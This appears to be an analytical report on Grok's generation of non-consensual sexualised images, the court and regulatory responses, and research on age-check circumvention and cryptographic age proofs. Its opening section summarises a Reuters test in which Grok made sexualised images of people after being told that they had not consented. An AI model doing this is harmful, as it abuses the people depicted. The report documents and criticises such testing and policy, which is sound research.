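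Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person. One reporter asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a bikini and added that they hadn't asked her permission, and Grok made it. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

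Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and with batches this small, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex, so their results don't cover those. They also wrote the prompts to see whether Grok would fail, so 82% isn't an estimate of how often it complied with ordinary users.

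Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images, so refusing was technically possible at the time. The rule they were applying is less clear. ChatGPT cited the missing consent in one reply, so perhaps it would have made the picture for a user who claimed to have permission. Testing this would require repeating the requests with a claim that the person had consented.

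In the Grok test, reporters said that they lacked consent, and Grok often made the picture anyway. Better verification would not have changed this result, because the reporters had already supplied the fact that a consent check is meant to discover. Consent is hard to check because a user who lacks it can claim to have it. But hardly anyone gains by falsely admitting that they lack it, so a provider can take the admission at face value. The reporters' admissions were presumably untrue, since they were using one another's photographs for a joint test, but Grok had no evidence of this.

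Vergnolle argues that xAI prioritized speed, edginess and market value, and so removed Grok's guardrails or never built them. She cites internal documents that put the company's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The other three chatbots' refusals are more consistent with her explanation than with a technical obstacle.

### From the first restrictions to December 2026

xAI went on adding safeguards, and outsiders went on finding gaps. In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that it had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner objected that X hadn't said what total it had halved, and xAI had no figures at all to show that its measures worked on the app and website.

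The same month, Offlimits, a Dutch organisation, took the companies to court in Amsterdam. Shortly before the hearing, it used Grok to make a video of an undressed person, and The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reports that the court found reasonable doubt about the safeguards. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the order bars Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent. xAI had no means of checking either consent or residence, so Offlimits (2026) maintains that the company can't offer the function anywhere in the world without facing a penalty of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million.

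On 11 June, the Canadian commissioner found that both companies had broken the privacy law and had still not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed and refused to suspend the image generator, but they committed to annual outside audits with statistics on effectiveness, which would be the first real measure of the filters. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarised a WIRED investigation that had found sexualised deepfakes still on Grok's platform. xAI took down the ones WIRED had found. These images may have predated the new filters, so they are better evidence of how well xAI removed images than of what Grok would still generate.

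In August, a Minnesota law forced a stricter version of the ban. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the law's definition of "nudify" as altering or generating a realistic image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition doesn't mention consent. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI switched the capability off for users in the state and that its moderation of their image-editing prompts rose by more than 10%.

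That increase is odd, because xAI's own rules already banned users everywhere from nudifying real people. Either xAI had enforced that rule loosely before, or the stricter filter also blocked edits that the rule allowed, and the published figure doesn't separate the two. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI told the court that Grok has "rigorous protections", and it is suing users it accuses of evading them.

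Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations in January and have not finished. The British regulator's inquiry, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), narrowed in October to X's duties on illegal content and has yet to produce provisional findings. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images because the British law doesn't cover that. The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on systems that make intimate images without consent took effect the same week.

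### What blanket refusal costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider receives 1,000,000 image requests, of which 5,000 are abusive. Its filters block 98% of the abusive requests and wrongly block 2% of the rest, about what the pair of classifiers described earlier would achieve. The provider then refuses 4,900 abusive requests and misses 100. It also refuses 19,900 of the 995,000 legitimate requests. About 80% of its refusals are therefore mistaken, despite the filters' low error rates, because legitimate requests far outnumber abusive ones.

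The proportion depends heavily on how common abuse is. In the table, the filters and the total of one million requests stay the same, and only the abusive share changes.

| Abusive share of requests | Abusive requests stopped | Abusive requests missed | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,900 | 100 | 19,900 | 80% |
| 5% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 28% |
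| 41% | 401,800 | 8,200 | 11,800 | 3% |

The last row is based on the share of Grok's images that Conger and colleagues classed as sexualised images of women, counting all of them as abusive. At that share, 97% of the filter's refusals would have been correct, so xAI could not have argued that it would mostly block innocent users. But with a 2% miss rate, the filter would still have let through about 36,000 abusive images out of 4.4 million, leaving a great many victims.

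Better classifiers would reduce mistaken refusals, such as the rejection of a beach holiday photo, but even a perfect classifier would refuse every request that the ban covers. Those requests could include a couple's pictures for their own use, a surgeon's image showing a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, or a satirist's picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. News editors and painters also have reasons to depict real bodies.

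xAI makes a version of this argument against Minnesota. Its lawyers contend that the law reaches some consensual images, which seems right given the definition. Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* quotes the company's claim that it had "no practical choice but to restrict" image editing, and that the law would chill lawful speech. As Ticong points out, xAI's own rules already prohibit some of the conduct that the law targets. There is a difference, though, between a company's rule and a law. An adult whom one provider turns away can look for another, whereas a law can bind every provider in the state.

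Defenders of the ban answer that the harm is severe and irreversible. Three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and of dozens of other women. He used a family photo from one woman's private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify and notify the others. None of the women can be sure where the images are now.

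*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should measure success by prevention instead of takedowns. European rules mostly act after publication and rely on victims to find and report the images. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including one in six of the women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live on those sites, while many of the others had pages that linked their names to nudification tools. The argument for prevention doesn't depend on the exact count.

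For realistic sexual images of real people, the defenders have the better argument. In the example with rare abuse, the provider refuses about four legitimate requests for every abusive one it stops. Most of the legitimate users could make their picture some other way, but the person in an abusive image can't get it back. Refusal becomes harder to justify as the banned class grows. A rule against bikinis would also block pictures for swimwear shops and family albums, and the images it prevents would do less damage on average. A provider could make exceptions for adults who enrol their own faces, but it would then be checking consent for those users, with all the weaknesses of Sora's enrolment.

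### Content that gives no clue

The birthday video passes all of these filters whether or not the woman in it agreed, because the prompt is polite, her face isn't famous, and the output shows her clothed and singing at a table.

A provider could ban all realistic videos of real people, much as OpenAI once barred users from uploading realistic faces to DALL·E. Suppose 1,000,000 users want to animate a photograph of someone they know, and 50,000 of them don't have that person's consent. The ban would stop all 50,000, but it would also turn away the other 950,000, or 19 users with consent for every one without. Most of the videos it prevented would have done little harm. A provider whose main business is animating family photographs would have to close.

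Some of them would do a lot of harm, though. A content filter wouldn't normally flag a clip in which the colleague calmly announces that she is leaving her husband. She might have agreed to act in the scene for a friend's short film, or a stranger might send the clip to her husband.

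## What happened when governments made age checks compulsory?

A content filter can't tell whether the woman in the birthday video agreed to it, so a provider that wants to enforce its consent rule has to check a fact that isn't in the request. Hardly anyone has measured how users of AI generators respond to such a check. But since 2023, governments in the United States, Britain and Australia have made websites check another such fact, the user's age, and researchers have tracked how users responded.

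Age should be easier to check than consent, because age is a fact about the user, while consent must come from a third person who is absent. If many people get past age checks, a provider has little reason to expect consent checks to work better.

### The three mandates

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Most of them cover websites where at least a third of the content is pornographic (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026, *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*). These sites must check a government-issued ID or use a comparable method instead of just asking visitors to tick a box. In some states, sites that don't comply risk fines of thousands of dollars a day. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025.

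Britain's main age-check duties took effect in July 2025. A service that allows users to post pornography, or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep under-18s from seeing it. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from checking a document to estimating age from a photo of their face. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine services that don't comply.

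Australia restricts accounts instead of content. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) lists ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children can still use platforms that allow access without an account.

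### Avoidance and spoofing

People get around age checks by avoidance or spoofing. They avoid a check by using another service or by appearing to be somewhere else, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a server in another place so that a user in Texas seems to be in California. They spoof a check by passing it with false evidence, such as someone else's ID. A more accurate check reduces spoofing but not avoidance, and a stricter check may increase avoidance.

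Researchers use "circumvention" and "bypassing" for various mixtures of the two. Brown and colleagues use "circumvention" for the time people kept spending on sites that had restricted access, which they attribute to VPNs. A British survey counts children as having bypassed a check if they got round it in any way, including by typing a false date of birth. The headline figures therefore can't be compared until it is clear what each study counted.

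### The United States, where the largest site withdrew

Pornhub, the most visited pornography site, responded to state age-check laws by blocking all users, including adults, in almost every state that passed one. Its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and kept operating.

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of the restrictions using data from Comscore, a company that compensates people for installing software that records which websites they visit. The data cover about 555,000 devices from 2022 to 2024. Comscore knows where each device's owner lives, so visits through a VPN still count towards the right state. The researchers compared devices in 15 states where restrictions began with devices in states that had none at the time. Time spent on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, so they attributed the gap that opened afterwards to the restrictions.

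Before the restrictions, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most-used adult sites. The table shows what happened to that time in the second month after Pornhub withdrew.

| What became of the time | Minutes per device per week | Of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| It was on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | About 50 |
| It continued on sites that had restricted access | 1.41 | About 30 |
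| It moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | About 10 |
| It ended | 0.49 | About 10 |

Of 100 hours, 50 were spent on sites that the laws never reached in practice. Time on the sites that the restrictions did reach fell by only a fifth, from 50 hours to 40.

The study mainly measures what people do when a service withdraws, so it does not show that four in five people beat an age check. Pornhub users in Texas had no check to pass, even if they were willing to show a driving licence. Everyone in the panel was an adult, so the continued use was by people the laws were never meant to stop. The results are good evidence of how easily users can move elsewhere, but not of whether the laws protected children.

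The researchers inferred that people used VPNs for the 30 hours that continued on restricted sites, but did not observe it. The inference is strong for Pornhub, where about 46% of the time spent remained after the block, because few people would spend that long looking at a notice that the site was unavailable. But Pornhub accounts for only 0.64 of the 1.41 minutes, or about 14 of the 30 hours. The inference is weaker for the other 16 hours, which were on smaller sites. Some of those sites let users in after a real age check, and the study counts an adult who legally passed one as circumventing it.

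Brown and colleagues consider such cases unimportant because Pornhub accounted for "the vast majority" of time on the compliant sites, but its share in their figures was 59%. They also classified the sites partly by visiting them in May 2026, so they would count a site as restricted even if it began restricting access only after the data ended in 2024. VPNs probably explain much of the 16 hours, but some of that time may have involved no circumvention.

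The hours that moved to other sites went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX. The researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites, presumably because these two large, familiar sites were still open.

The study's indirect evidence on how minors responded is conflicting. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may have responded similarly. Yet viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that some children stopped. The panel also does not record private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, although Pornhub says that most of its American visitors use phones.

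In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google search data to study the same laws. They compared each state with a weighted average of states that had no such law (a synthetic control). Three months after the laws passed, searches were down 51% for the main compliant site, up 48.1% for a large non-compliant site, and up 23.6% for VPN services.

The search data moved in the same direction as the browsing data, but the percentages can't be added together because each is relative to a different starting level. A 48% rise for a less popular site may be far fewer searches than a 51% fall for a more popular one. People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one. Brown and colleagues point out that Google Trends locates people by their internet connection. Anyone who searches through a VPN may therefore be missing from their own state's figures, and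 part of the 51% fall may come from people who never stopped visiting the site.

Many sites now run checks. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification providers on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, and on more than 500 in New York, which has no mandate. Other states' laws cover most of the sites with checks in New York, so some companies evidently apply one state's rule more widely than they have to. The researchers still call compliance low among sites that describe themselves as mainly adult.

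### Britain, where the large sites stayed

In Britain the largest sites introduced checks and stayed open, so the British evidence is more useful for judging the checks themselves. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers mainly the first six months of the new duties. Ofcom demanded data from 32 services: 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. Their users completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, compared with 3 million in the previous six months. The sample isn't representative, and the total doesn't measure how well the checks worked.

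By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites, including all of the top ten, checked ages. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 were open to anyone. The number with checks is up from 41 in August 2025, but it has slipped since January 2026 because unchecked sites have become more popular and displaced checked ones from the list. The top 100 receive only a little over a fifth of British visitors to adult sites. When Ofcom sorted 226 sites by their earlier traffic, about 90% of the busier ones had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the quieter ones.

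Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8 to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited at least one pornography site. A visit meant having a page open for at least a second, even if it showed only a request for proof of age, and 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. The children visited 257 sites in total, 47% of which had no age check. Half of the children who visited any pornography site, or 4% of the panel, reached at least one without an age check.

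Ofcom takes the short visits as a sign that checks deter children, and this is probably true of some of them. Children left sooner when the check covered the whole landing page than when the site showed them pictures first. But a child looking for a site that will let him in also makes short visits. Ofcom describes a 14-year-old boy who spent 25 minutes in one session moving between a search engine and 15 sites. If a child makes forty five-second visits and then spends twenty minutes on a site without checks, 98% of his visits are short, even though the checks did not stop him from finding a site he could use.

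Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in an earlier round of tracking, before the duties took effect. Their visits to Pornhub, which had introduced a check in Britain, fell from 122 to eight. Four of the five visited more sites than before, and a boy who had used only Pornhub in the first round visited 25 sites in the second. Five children are too few to support an estimate, but their behavior changed in the same direction as that of the American adults.

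Search engines made this easier. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% came directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general pornographic searches on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. The law doesn't require search engines to check ages the way it requires pornography sites to, but Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

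It is harder to say where the adults went. Ofcom followed the estimated traffic of 58 sites and found that it fell sharply at those that had introduced checks. Traffic at the 17 sites without checks stayed broadly stable overall, although ten of them grew, one from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Most of the lost visits therefore can't have moved to those sites. Ofcom mentions that people may have chosen sites outside the sample, used VPNs that the traffic data missed, or watched less, but it can't say how much each contributed. Some people seem to have left because they were reluctant to hand over personal data.

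VPN use rose after the duties took effect. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, cites Ofcom figures showing that daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. That was still roughly 150,000 more than before the duties, though nobody knows how many of these users were children.

### How 5% and 39% can both be right

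Ofcom concludes that circumvention by children "appears low", based partly on a survey in which 5% of 11 to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The day before Ofcom's report came out, the government published the BMG survey, in which 39% of the same age group said they had got round an age check. The two findings are compatible because the surveys asked about different things.

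| What 11 to 17-year-olds reported | Period | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a VPN to reach content or features for older people (Ofcom) | Past six months | 5% | Avoidance |
| Got past a check by changing their apparent location (BMG Research) | Ever | 10% | Avoidance |
| Got past a check by pretending to be someone else (BMG Research) | Ever | 24% | Spoofing, often with only a false birth date |
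| Got round any check in any way (BMG Research) | Ever | 39% | Both |
| Chose a service because it had no check or an easy one (BMG Research) | Ever | 53% | Both |

The 39% covers a child's whole life online and every kind of check, so it includes a 17-year-old who typed a false birth date into a games site at the age of ten. Ofcom doesn't accept self-declared ages as highly effective age assurance, so a false birth date isn't a failure of the checks that its report assesses. The 5% and the 10% are the most comparable figures, but they cover periods of different lengths, which could explain much of the gap.

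BMG's figures also give a rough estimate of how many children spoofed a serious check. Of the 24% of children who had pretended to be someone else, 11% said they had used a parent's or relative's ID, 5% another person's ID, and 6% an altered image or a disguise. If no child did more than one of these, they add up to 22% of that group, or about 5% of all children.

That 5% is a small share, but only 45% of children had ever encountered a serious check, meaning a face estimate, an ID upload, a payment-card check or a third-party identity app. As a share of that group, the 5% becomes about 12%. The higher figure better describes how children fare when they face such a check, though it could rise or fall as more of them do. Neither figure is a false acceptance rate, because a child may try many times and remember only the success.

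All of these numbers depend on children telling the truth about breaking rules. In most of the interviews, a parent answered first and then handed over the device. Some children will have hidden what they did, and others may have boasted. BMG found that 4% of children said they had changed their apparent location to pass a check but had not earlier reported ever using a VPN, which is a sign of hiding. BMG suggests they answered the later question more freely because it stressed that nobody would see their individual answers.

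The finding that 53% of British children chose a service for its weak or missing checks may be the most useful one for anyone designing a check, because these children never had to defeat one. Of those who had picked a service with no check, 52% wanted games, 38% wanted chat or messaging apps, and 21%, or about 8% of all children, wanted adult content. BMG warns that some children may have been thinking of services that don't need a check.

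BMG asked the children who had got round a check what might make them less likely to do it again. The most common answer was checks that were more accurate or harder to get round (44%), followed by a permanent ban on their account (40%) and a message to their parents (39%), while 12% said that nothing would. The children were guessing about their own future behaviour, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The ban and the message to parents both work by attaching a consequence to a known person, but neither would affect a child who has already moved to another site. A false consent declaration similarly matters more when the provider can trace the account.

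### Australia, where many accounts stayed open

Australia's early results were good. *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that the large platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that they had removed more than 300,000 others by March. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she was "very pleased".

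These figures count accounts, though, and a child can have several or open a new one. eSafety's survey, which is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, shows a smaller change. Three months into the ban, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most of the children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or made new ones.

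The panel compares the same group before and after the law, with no similar country for comparison. Children tend to join social media as they get older, so the share with accounts might have risen a little over those months without the law. The true effect may therefore be somewhat larger than ten points.

Two other figures are higher than the panel's 42.1%. ABC News reports that in government research, seven in ten underage children "continued to hold accounts" on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. This can be consistent with the panel's figure if the seven in ten is a share of children who already had accounts, as "continued" implies. ABC News also cites a study in the *British Medical Journal* in which 85% of a group of 12 to 17-year-olds still used the restricted platforms. But the law doesn't apply to 16 and 17-year-olds, and it doesn't forbid use without an account.

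The evaluation cites the platforms' failure to put effective age checks in place, rather than VPNs or fake IDs, as the main reason accounts survived. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that some platforms invited children to take an age check even though they had already given an age under 16, and that some let them repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. Platforms also did too little to stop under-16s from opening new accounts and made it hard to report existing ones.

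Repeated attempts make a facial age check easier to pass, as they do a voice match. If one attempt wrongly passed a 14-year-old 20% of the time, five independent attempts would get her through 67% of the time. Attempts with the same face aren't fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but changing the lighting or angle would still help her. A provider can prevent most of this by limiting attempts, without improving the software.

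Inman Grant compares the ban to a speed limit, which isn't a failure just because some people speed. She is right that a rule can do good without full compliance, and there are small signs of the changing norms she hopes for. The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. But the comparison only works if most people comply, and three months into the ban, most children who had accounts before it still had one.

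Children also don't seem to have moved to other platforms in large numbers. eSafety found that downloads of alternative apps jumped at first, but usage did not grow to match. Pornography users can easily replace one site with another, but a social network is of little use to a child whose friends aren't on it, and most of those friends were still on Instagram and TikTok.

Enforcement has been slow. To obtain a fine, eSafety must prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and showing that children still have accounts isn't enough. The court must examine what steps were available, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty, and The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026) linked the change to growing evidence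 that the ban had done little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reported that the new maximum would be A$99 million and that the bill would let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails.

By October eSafety had wider powers to gather evidence and was using them to prepare Federal Court cases over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reported this from an interview with the communications minister. The article gave the maximum penalty as A$109.2 million, while ABC News still gave A$49.5 million in November. That month the High Court heard two challenges to the law, one of them from Reddit. The three-month results appear to be the only ones from the panel so far, and eSafety plans to publish more until 2028.

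### Does a good check work on a single service?

Ofcom's guidance sets four criteria for a highly effective age check. Technical accuracy is how well the method tells adults from children, which services usually express as error rates. Robustness is how well it works on different devices, in poor conditions and against people who try to fool it. Reliability means that it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence, and services tend to support this with outside certification and regular reviews. Fairness means that it works about equally well for different groups and doesn't, for example, misjudge one ethnic group more often than another.

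A provider could judge a consent check by the same four criteria, but they cover only what happens when someone takes the check. A site's check could meet all four and still have no effect on a user who goes to another site.

Ofcom concludes that age assurance works on individual services that deploy it correctly, but does not yet work across the sector, because users move to sites without it.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but Ofcom words it more strongly than its evidence supports. Traffic to checked sites fell and children's visits to them were short, so the checks certainly turned people away. But Ofcom gives no figure for how many children took a check and passed. It reports that on average 57.8% of users who completed a check were classed as adults, but not how many of them really were adults. There is also little evidence on adults whom the checks wrongly refused,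 because only six of the 32 services supplied data on successful appeals.

The phrase "deployed correctly" also makes the conclusion hard to disprove. In December 2025, dating services with age checks still attracted roughly a tenth of 15 to 17-year-olds. Ofcom responds that these services are now adding safeguards such as liveness checks and a challenge age, which requires a second check for anyone who looks close to 18. These safeguards may well fix the problem, but if every check that lets children through counts as incorrectly deployed, no result could show that correctly deployed checks fail. Testing the claim would require a trial in which teenagers known to be 15, 16 or 17 attempt a check that Ofcom has approved in advance.

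The second half has much better support, including from the American data. The overall reduction in use can be roughly calculated by multiplying the share of use that the restrictions reach by the share of that use which ends. In the United States, the restrictions reached 51% of use and 21% of that use ended. These rounded figures give a reduction of about 11%, close to the 10% that Brown and colleagues report. Even a perfect check on the sites that complied could not have raised the share of use that the restrictions reached.

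If all 25 sites had restricted access and their users had behaved like those of the compliant sites, about 59% of the time spent on them would have continued. Nobody could have moved to another large site, so up to 41% might have ended, four times the actual figure, though some of the people who did move would surely have found a VPN or a smaller site instead. Getting more services to restrict access could therefore matter more than improving any single check. Ofcom seems to agree. It has opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since introduced checks or blocked British users.

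An AI provider can avoid part of this problem by applying its consent check everywhere. Users can get around a rule that applies in one place, such as xAI's decision to switch off nudification for users in Minnesota, by using a VPN, but hiding their location doesn't help if the check applies everywhere. They can still go to a competitor without a check or download a model to run themselves, which are the equivalents of going to XVideos or XNXX.

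Age checks also differ from consent checks in who is harmed when a user moves to an unchecked service. The law is trying to protect the child who visits a pornography site, so each visit that a check prevents helps that child, even one who later finds an unchecked site. If the man with the dinner photograph fails a consent check and makes the same video with another generator, his colleague is no better off than if the first provider had never asked. She benefits only if he gives up or if the other generator makes a video too poor for anyone to believe.

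## What does proving a fact cost in privacy, and can cryptography lower the cost?

Some adults leave sites that check ages because they don't want to hand over the evidence. Ofcom estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites in Britain fell by roughly a third after the checks began, probably in part for this reason. An AI provider that demanded proof before animating a photograph would presumably lose honest users in the same way. How many it lost would depend on what the proof revealed, who received it and how long they kept it.

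### Ways to prove an age

A site with an age limit needs to know only whether a visitor is old enough, but most of the evidence people can offer contains far more information.

| Method | What the user reveals | Who receives it | What they could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document with selfie | Name, birth date, document number, face | Usually an outside vendor | Images of the document and the face |
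| Facial age estimation | A picture of the face, without a name | A vendor, or only the phone if the software runs there | The picture, although nobody needs it after the estimate |
| Payment card | Card number and billing details | A payment company and the bank | A record of the check beside the customer's name |
| Mobile operator | Phone number | A vendor and the operator | A record of the enquiry beside the subscriber's name |
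| Email history | Email address | A vendor that looks up where the address has been in use | The address, which identifies the user on many other sites |
| Reusable digital identity | A document once, then only "over 18" | The identity company sees the document, and each site sees the result | An identity record and, in some designs, a list of sites visited |
| Signal from the phone or app store | An age range | The app or site that asks | The birth date in the user's account, which the phone maker or store already has |

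Ofcom lists the first six among the methods that can be highly effective, along with open banking, in which a bank confirms the customer's age. Ofcom will report on app stores by January 2027. A signal from a phone reveals very little, but it is only as reliable as the birth date someone entered when setting up the account.

Most people choose to show their face to prove their age. On the 19 pornography services that Ofcom studied, facial estimation made up 68% of the checks completed between July and November 2025. Email history (offered by only five services) and mobile operators (offered by only two) made up 12% each. Digital identity services accounted for just 2%, although 12 of the 19 offered them. Documents, cards and all other methods made up the remaining 6% or so.

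These shares partly reflect what each site offered. One provider offered five methods but not facial estimation, and 55% of its completed checks used email and 24% used a mobile operator. Another dropped digital identity services after a week because the process was "long" and users gave up. A reusable proof takes time to set up and saves time only on later visits, so someone who wants to see one site has little reason to set one up.

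Cards are unpopular for a different reason. In Ofcom's survey of people who had watched pornography online, eight in ten felt uncomfortable about proving their age with a credit card. Only 6% of them used paid-for sites, where a card check would require no new information.

The checks themselves are cheap. The median service paid about £0.06 per check, and none paid more than £0.30. Most services that could estimate their set-up costs put them in the tens of thousands of pounds. But a site that can't recognise returning visitors may have to check them each time, so 50 visits by one person would cost £3 instead of £0.06. The site could avoid this expense by remembering visitors, but many of them would rather it didn't. An AI provider with signed-in users could check each user's age once, but it would need a new consent check for every person depicted.

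### Where the documents end up

Almost all the pornography services hire outside vendors to check ages. Some told Ofcom that privacy was one reason, because the vendor sends back little more than the result. This shifts some of the risk from a data breach from the site to the vendor. A draft published through the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, warns that requiring credentials everywhere can create large stores of sensitive data at central intermediaries. Once that data leaks, it may be impossible to secure again.

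Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, had a breach of this kind in 2025, when hackers stole photographs of government identity documents that users had sent in. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports the company's figure of about 70,000 users and the hackers' claim of more than two million photographs. If both were true, users would have sent almost 30 photographs each on average, which is hard to believe. The true number is uncertain because hackers gain from exaggerating a theft and companies gain from playing it down. Discord blamed "a breach of a third party service provider, 5CA", according to Fortune (2026), and said that the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams.

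The vendor had the photographs because it used them to review age appeals. People appeal when a check puts them below the age limit, so even a service whose checks collect hardly any data can accumulate documents from the people it misclassifies. If facial estimation wrongly refused 3% of a million adults and all of them appealed, the service would receive 30,000 identity documents.

Deleting documents quickly reduces the damage. When Discord later tested another vendor, Persona, it said that information could be stored for up to seven days, Fortune reports. But a vendor that received 10,000 documents a day and kept each one for a week would have 70,000 at any moment, equal to the number of users in Discord's estimate.

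### How a phone can prove "over 18" and nothing else

Cryptography allows a user to show a document once and afterwards prove to each site only the fact it needs. The European Union is developing an age-verification app that works this way. The European Commission's *Threat Model* describes four parts of the system: an app on the user's phone, an issuer that checks the user's age, the site that requests proof of age, and a public list of approved issuers.

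Suppose a video generator admits only adults, so the man with the dinner photograph has to prove his age. He first enrols with an issuer, using either a national electronic ID or his passport. If he uses his passport, his phone reads its chip and he takes a video selfie, which software compares with the passport photograph.

The issuer then writes a short statement, "this person is over 18", and signs it digitally with a secret key. It publishes a matching key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If somebody changes even one character of the statement, the check fails. The man's phone stores a batch of about 30 of these signed statements, which expire within three months.

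A digital driving licence works similarly but holds more facts. Its issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each fact. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and mixing in a random value stops anyone from recovering the data from it. The phone sends the signed list and only the fact the site asked for, so the name and address stay hidden.

When the man opens the generator, it sends his phone a random number that the phone must include in its answer, so that nobody can record the answer and reuse it. The app shows him which site is asking, and he approves with a PIN or a fingerprint. In the simpler version of the system, the phone sends one signed statement and deletes its own copy. The generator checks the signature, looks up the issuer on the public list, and lets him in without ever contacting the issuer.

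The weakness of this version is that each signature is a unique string of characters, so anyone who sees the same one twice knows that it came from the same phone. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, solves this by letting the phone prove that it has a valid signature without revealing the signature.

A small example shows how you can prove that you have something without showing it. Say a woman's secret number is 3, and everybody knows that 2 raised to that number is 8. She picks a random number, 4, and sends a checker 2⁴ = 16. The checker replies with a random challenge, 2. She multiplies her secret by the challenge, adds her random number, and sends the result, 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. The checker calculates 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and compares it with 16 × 8² = 1,024. They match because 2¹⁰ = 2⁴ × (2³)².

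An impostor who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but he couldn't predict which challenge he would get. The 10 doesn't reveal the secret either, because it also contains her random number. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 3 from the 8, but real systems use remainders after division by enormous numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from those.

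The European app proves something more complicated, but it also uses a commitment, a challenge and a response. Programmers turn the site's questions (is the signature valid, and does the statement say "over 18"?) into a fixed series of calculations called a circuit. The phone proves that it has data for which the circuit outputs yes. It derives the challenge by hashing its own commitment, so it can send the whole proof in one message. Outside reviewers, including the security firm Trail of Bits, examined the scheme in 2025, and its developers fixed the problems the reviewers found.

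### What the issuer and the site can learn

Two proofs are unlinkable if nobody can tell whether they came from the same person. Hiding the person's name is not enough, because a site that saw the same signature on Monday and Friday could build a profile of that person without learning their name.

The table shows what each party learns from the proof if everyone's software works as specified.

| Who is looking | Signed statement, used once | Zero-knowledge proof |
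|---|---|---|
| The issuer alone | Who he is, but not which sites he visits | The same |
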